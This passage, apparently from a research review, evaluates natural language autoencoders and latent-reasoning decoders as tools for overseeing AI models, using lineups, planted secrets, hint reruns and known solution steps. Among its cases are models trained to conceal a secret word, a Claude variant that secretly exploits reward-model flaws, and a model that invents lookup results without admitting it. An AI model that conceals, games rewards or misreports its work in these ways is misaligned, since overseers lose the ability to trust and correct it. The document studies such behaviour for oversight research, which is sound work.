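What an overseer needs to know is whether a reader can use a description to tell what is true. In October 2026, Denamganaï tested this with *lineups* made from real chatbot conversations, 96 for an NLA of Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for one of Gemma-3-12B. The procedure could serve for any method that turns activations into text:

1. A model reads the conversation and writes a short, true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for.
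2. The same model edits the account into as many as eight false rivals, each with one or two claims altered. A "reality-shifting" adventure might become a "time-traveling" one.
3. A judge that sees only the NLA's description picks the account that fits it best.
4. The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.
5. The judge repeats the task with the description of a different conversation. This gives a *floor*, the score it can reach from clues in the lineup alone.

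The result is the share of the possible improvement over the floor that the description provides:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one, a gain of 12%. The table compares this result with those for other readers. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account, so that a reader can't succeed by recognizing the original wording.

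| Reader and evidence (Qwen) | Gain, original wording | Gain, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge, transcript | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Model judge, description | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstructor, description | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Probe, activation | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The judge's gain was about 25% with Gemma's descriptions. The NLA's reconstructor did slightly better than the judge on the original wording, but its gain almost disappeared with the paraphrase, so it was matching words more than facts.

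The descriptions did identify the conversation. When the wrong options were true accounts of other conversations, the judge that read Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857, against a floor near 0.5. So the original paper's finding that NLAs get the theme right and the specifics wrong seems to hold for two other models.

The gap may be overstated for two reasons. The filter kept only rivals that a judge with the transcript had rejected, so the near-perfect results from the transcript are partly a product of the filter. The judge also had only one description per conversation, taken near the end, whereas Anthropic's auditors look for claims that recur across many tokens. Neither point explains why the descriptions did so poorly on facts that were plain in the conversation.

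The lineups also omit some of the errors that matter most for reasoning traces. Every rival had to contain something absent from the conversation, so none could merely swap the user and the agent or drop a "not". An evaluator who uses lineups for oversight should add rivals with these errors.

### Four substitutes for a reference

Lineups need known answers, which came from the conversation. Other experiments get their known answers from other sources, and each source has a different limitation.

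| Substitute | Where the known answer comes from | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the transcript | The text that the model read | Whether claims about plans or beliefs are right |
| Planted secrets | Training that the experimenter designed | Whether the method finds secrets that arose by themselves |
| Reruns without a hint | The change in the model's answer | Anything about causes that no one can remove |
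| Known solution steps | A worked solution to the problem | Whether the model used those steps |

**Claims about the transcript** are the easiest to check because a judge needs only the transcript and the description. Checking them can reveal an unreliable verbalizer, but it can't show that the verbalizer adds information beyond the transcript, because a summary of the prompt would also pass. Denamganaï cites a study in which nearly every NLA description contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. The study concluded that claims no one can check also deserve little trust. That is a sensible default, although a verbalizer that invents quotations could in principle still describe plans accurately.

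**Planted secrets** test whether a method can recover information that the transcript lacks. In the Taboo experiments, a model learns a secret word and has to conceal it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) described how such a model's activations differ from the original's, and recovered the word for most of the models tried.

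Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a harder task. The agents studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited supposed flaws in the models that score answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. The agents had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting those flaws. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, though the researchers had not reliably seen agents do so with earlier tools. However, an NLA trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the reason behind them.

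Both experiments test for a word or a theme, which is what NLAs do best. To test the details behind a verdict, an experimenter could train one model to hide its test edits and another to report them, then see whether a reader can use their descriptions to tell the two models apart.

**Reruns without a hint** come closest to answering the causal questions central to oversight. Denamganaï asked Qwen multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switched to the hinted answer when given the hint, the hint had caused the switch. In control cases, the same hint pointed to the answer the model also gave without it. The transcripts look alike in both cases, so distinguishing them requires the rerun.

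In this design, hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while control hints usually pointed to the right one. A judge that knew the correct answers could therefore attribute the answer to the hint whenever the hinted option was wrong. On one set of questions, this shortcut reached an AUC of 0.82 without any information about the model, so Denamganaï also scored a subset in which every hint was wrong. No reader of the descriptions had a gain above 8% on any version of the test, and none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Yet the activations contained information missing from the descriptions, since probes on the activations could partly predict whether the hint had caused the answer, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma.

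Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test in November on the somewhat newer Qwen3-8B and were more successful. Early in training, their NLA became better at revealing a hint's influence, but neither further training nor changes to the method improved it more. Their setup was more favorable because they described the activation at the hint and gave the judge 48 labeled descriptions to learn from. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. Denamganaï's probe results count against that explanation, at least for the two models Denamganaï studied.

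### Known solution steps

For latent reasoning, a worked solution can serve as the reference in place of the missing text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026) with two designs, Coconut and CODI, which feed an activation back into the model where an ordinary model would write a word. One test problem asks how long someone spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The known solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

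Fang and Marks had used the logit lens on enciphered reasoning. The decoder applied it to each latent step and kept the ten most likely tokens. A program then worked backwards from the answer and checked whether the numbers in the solution appeared in a valid order.

| Trace searched for | Share of problems in which it was found |
|---|---|
| Known solution, correct answer | 65–93% |
| Known solution, wrong answer | 24–36% |
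| Best of five solutions to other problems | 2–8% |

The last row is an essential control, because a search through ten tokens per step could find almost any solution by luck. The success rates also depend on a generous rule that lets the program take numbers from the question. Without that rule, the success rate for correct answers was 65% for one of the four models and only 8% to 17% for the other three. The latent steps of those three contained intermediate results but rarely the numbers that produced them.

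Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a check that needs no known solution. Their program proposes a step that could explain a decoded number, such as 10 × 3 = 30. It then changes one of the numbers in the problem and runs the model again. If the 10 becomes an 11, the decoded 30 should become 33. The program runs three such tests on each step. For the model with the best results, it found a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when at least one test per step had to succeed, 84% when at least two did, and 67% when all three did. A larger model with the same design scored up to 49 percentage points lower.

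The altered prompts make this better evidence than a plausible-looking decoding, because they tie each decoded number to particular numbers in the problem. But the evidence is correlational, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, since the model could represent a step without using it. On two logic tasks, their models gave almost the same answers without any latent steps. An evaluator should therefore remove the latent steps first and see whether the answers change, because there is little point in decoding steps the model doesn't need.

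The models were also tiny by current standards, with at most about a billion parameters, and they had learned latent reasoning from written solutions. A model that develops it another way may not follow steps that people would write down, so these figures are weak evidence about a system like GPT-6 Astra.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) adds a test of whether the answer agrees with the decoded reasoning. The test pairs each problem with a twin, changed so that an intermediate result is different. The decodings usually contained the twin's new value, and the answers followed the decoded reasoning far more often than they did with the comparison methods. But the decodings contained all the intermediate results in the right order for only about half the questions.

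All these tests check little besides numbers. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) reports that its decoder sometimes wrote "Ethan" for "Eliza" or "miles" for "meters", and calls such errors inconsequential. They may not matter for an arithmetic answer, but in a safety trace a swapped name could be a wrong-actor error.

### What descriptions add to an audit

Bazzani and Mossing make the best case for NLAs as an auditing tool. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to guess a blog author's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself for almost all of 32 ways of asking. The descriptions brought out knowledge that the model had but did not report when asked. An overseer with a stronger model would gain less, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

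In another test, which is close to the running example, Qwen3-8B had to look up facts that it could not obtain. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations at that point contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts without an invention, only about 1% of descriptions wrongly suggested one. The detection rate varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

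These successes are compatible with the poor lineup results. An auditor who reads many descriptions needs only one good lead, which can be confirmed by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led them to a batch of faulty training data. A false detail in one of those descriptions would have done no harm, but it could do a great deal of harm if an overseer based a verdict on that description alone.

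Further training can also make false claims rarer. After ordinary NLA training, Bazzani and Mossing added a final phase, one tenth as long, in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalized those it could refute. The claims became substantially more accurate, and most auditing scores did not fall. However, the judge ignored claims it couldn't check, so the improvement may not extend to the descriptions' claims about the model's intentions.

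When the same supervision ran throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the supervised one referred to a "likely university setting". The vague description makes fewer mistakes but would be of little use to an investigator. Claim precision alone would favor such descriptions, so evaluators should also measure how often the descriptions contain a planted secret or a known step.
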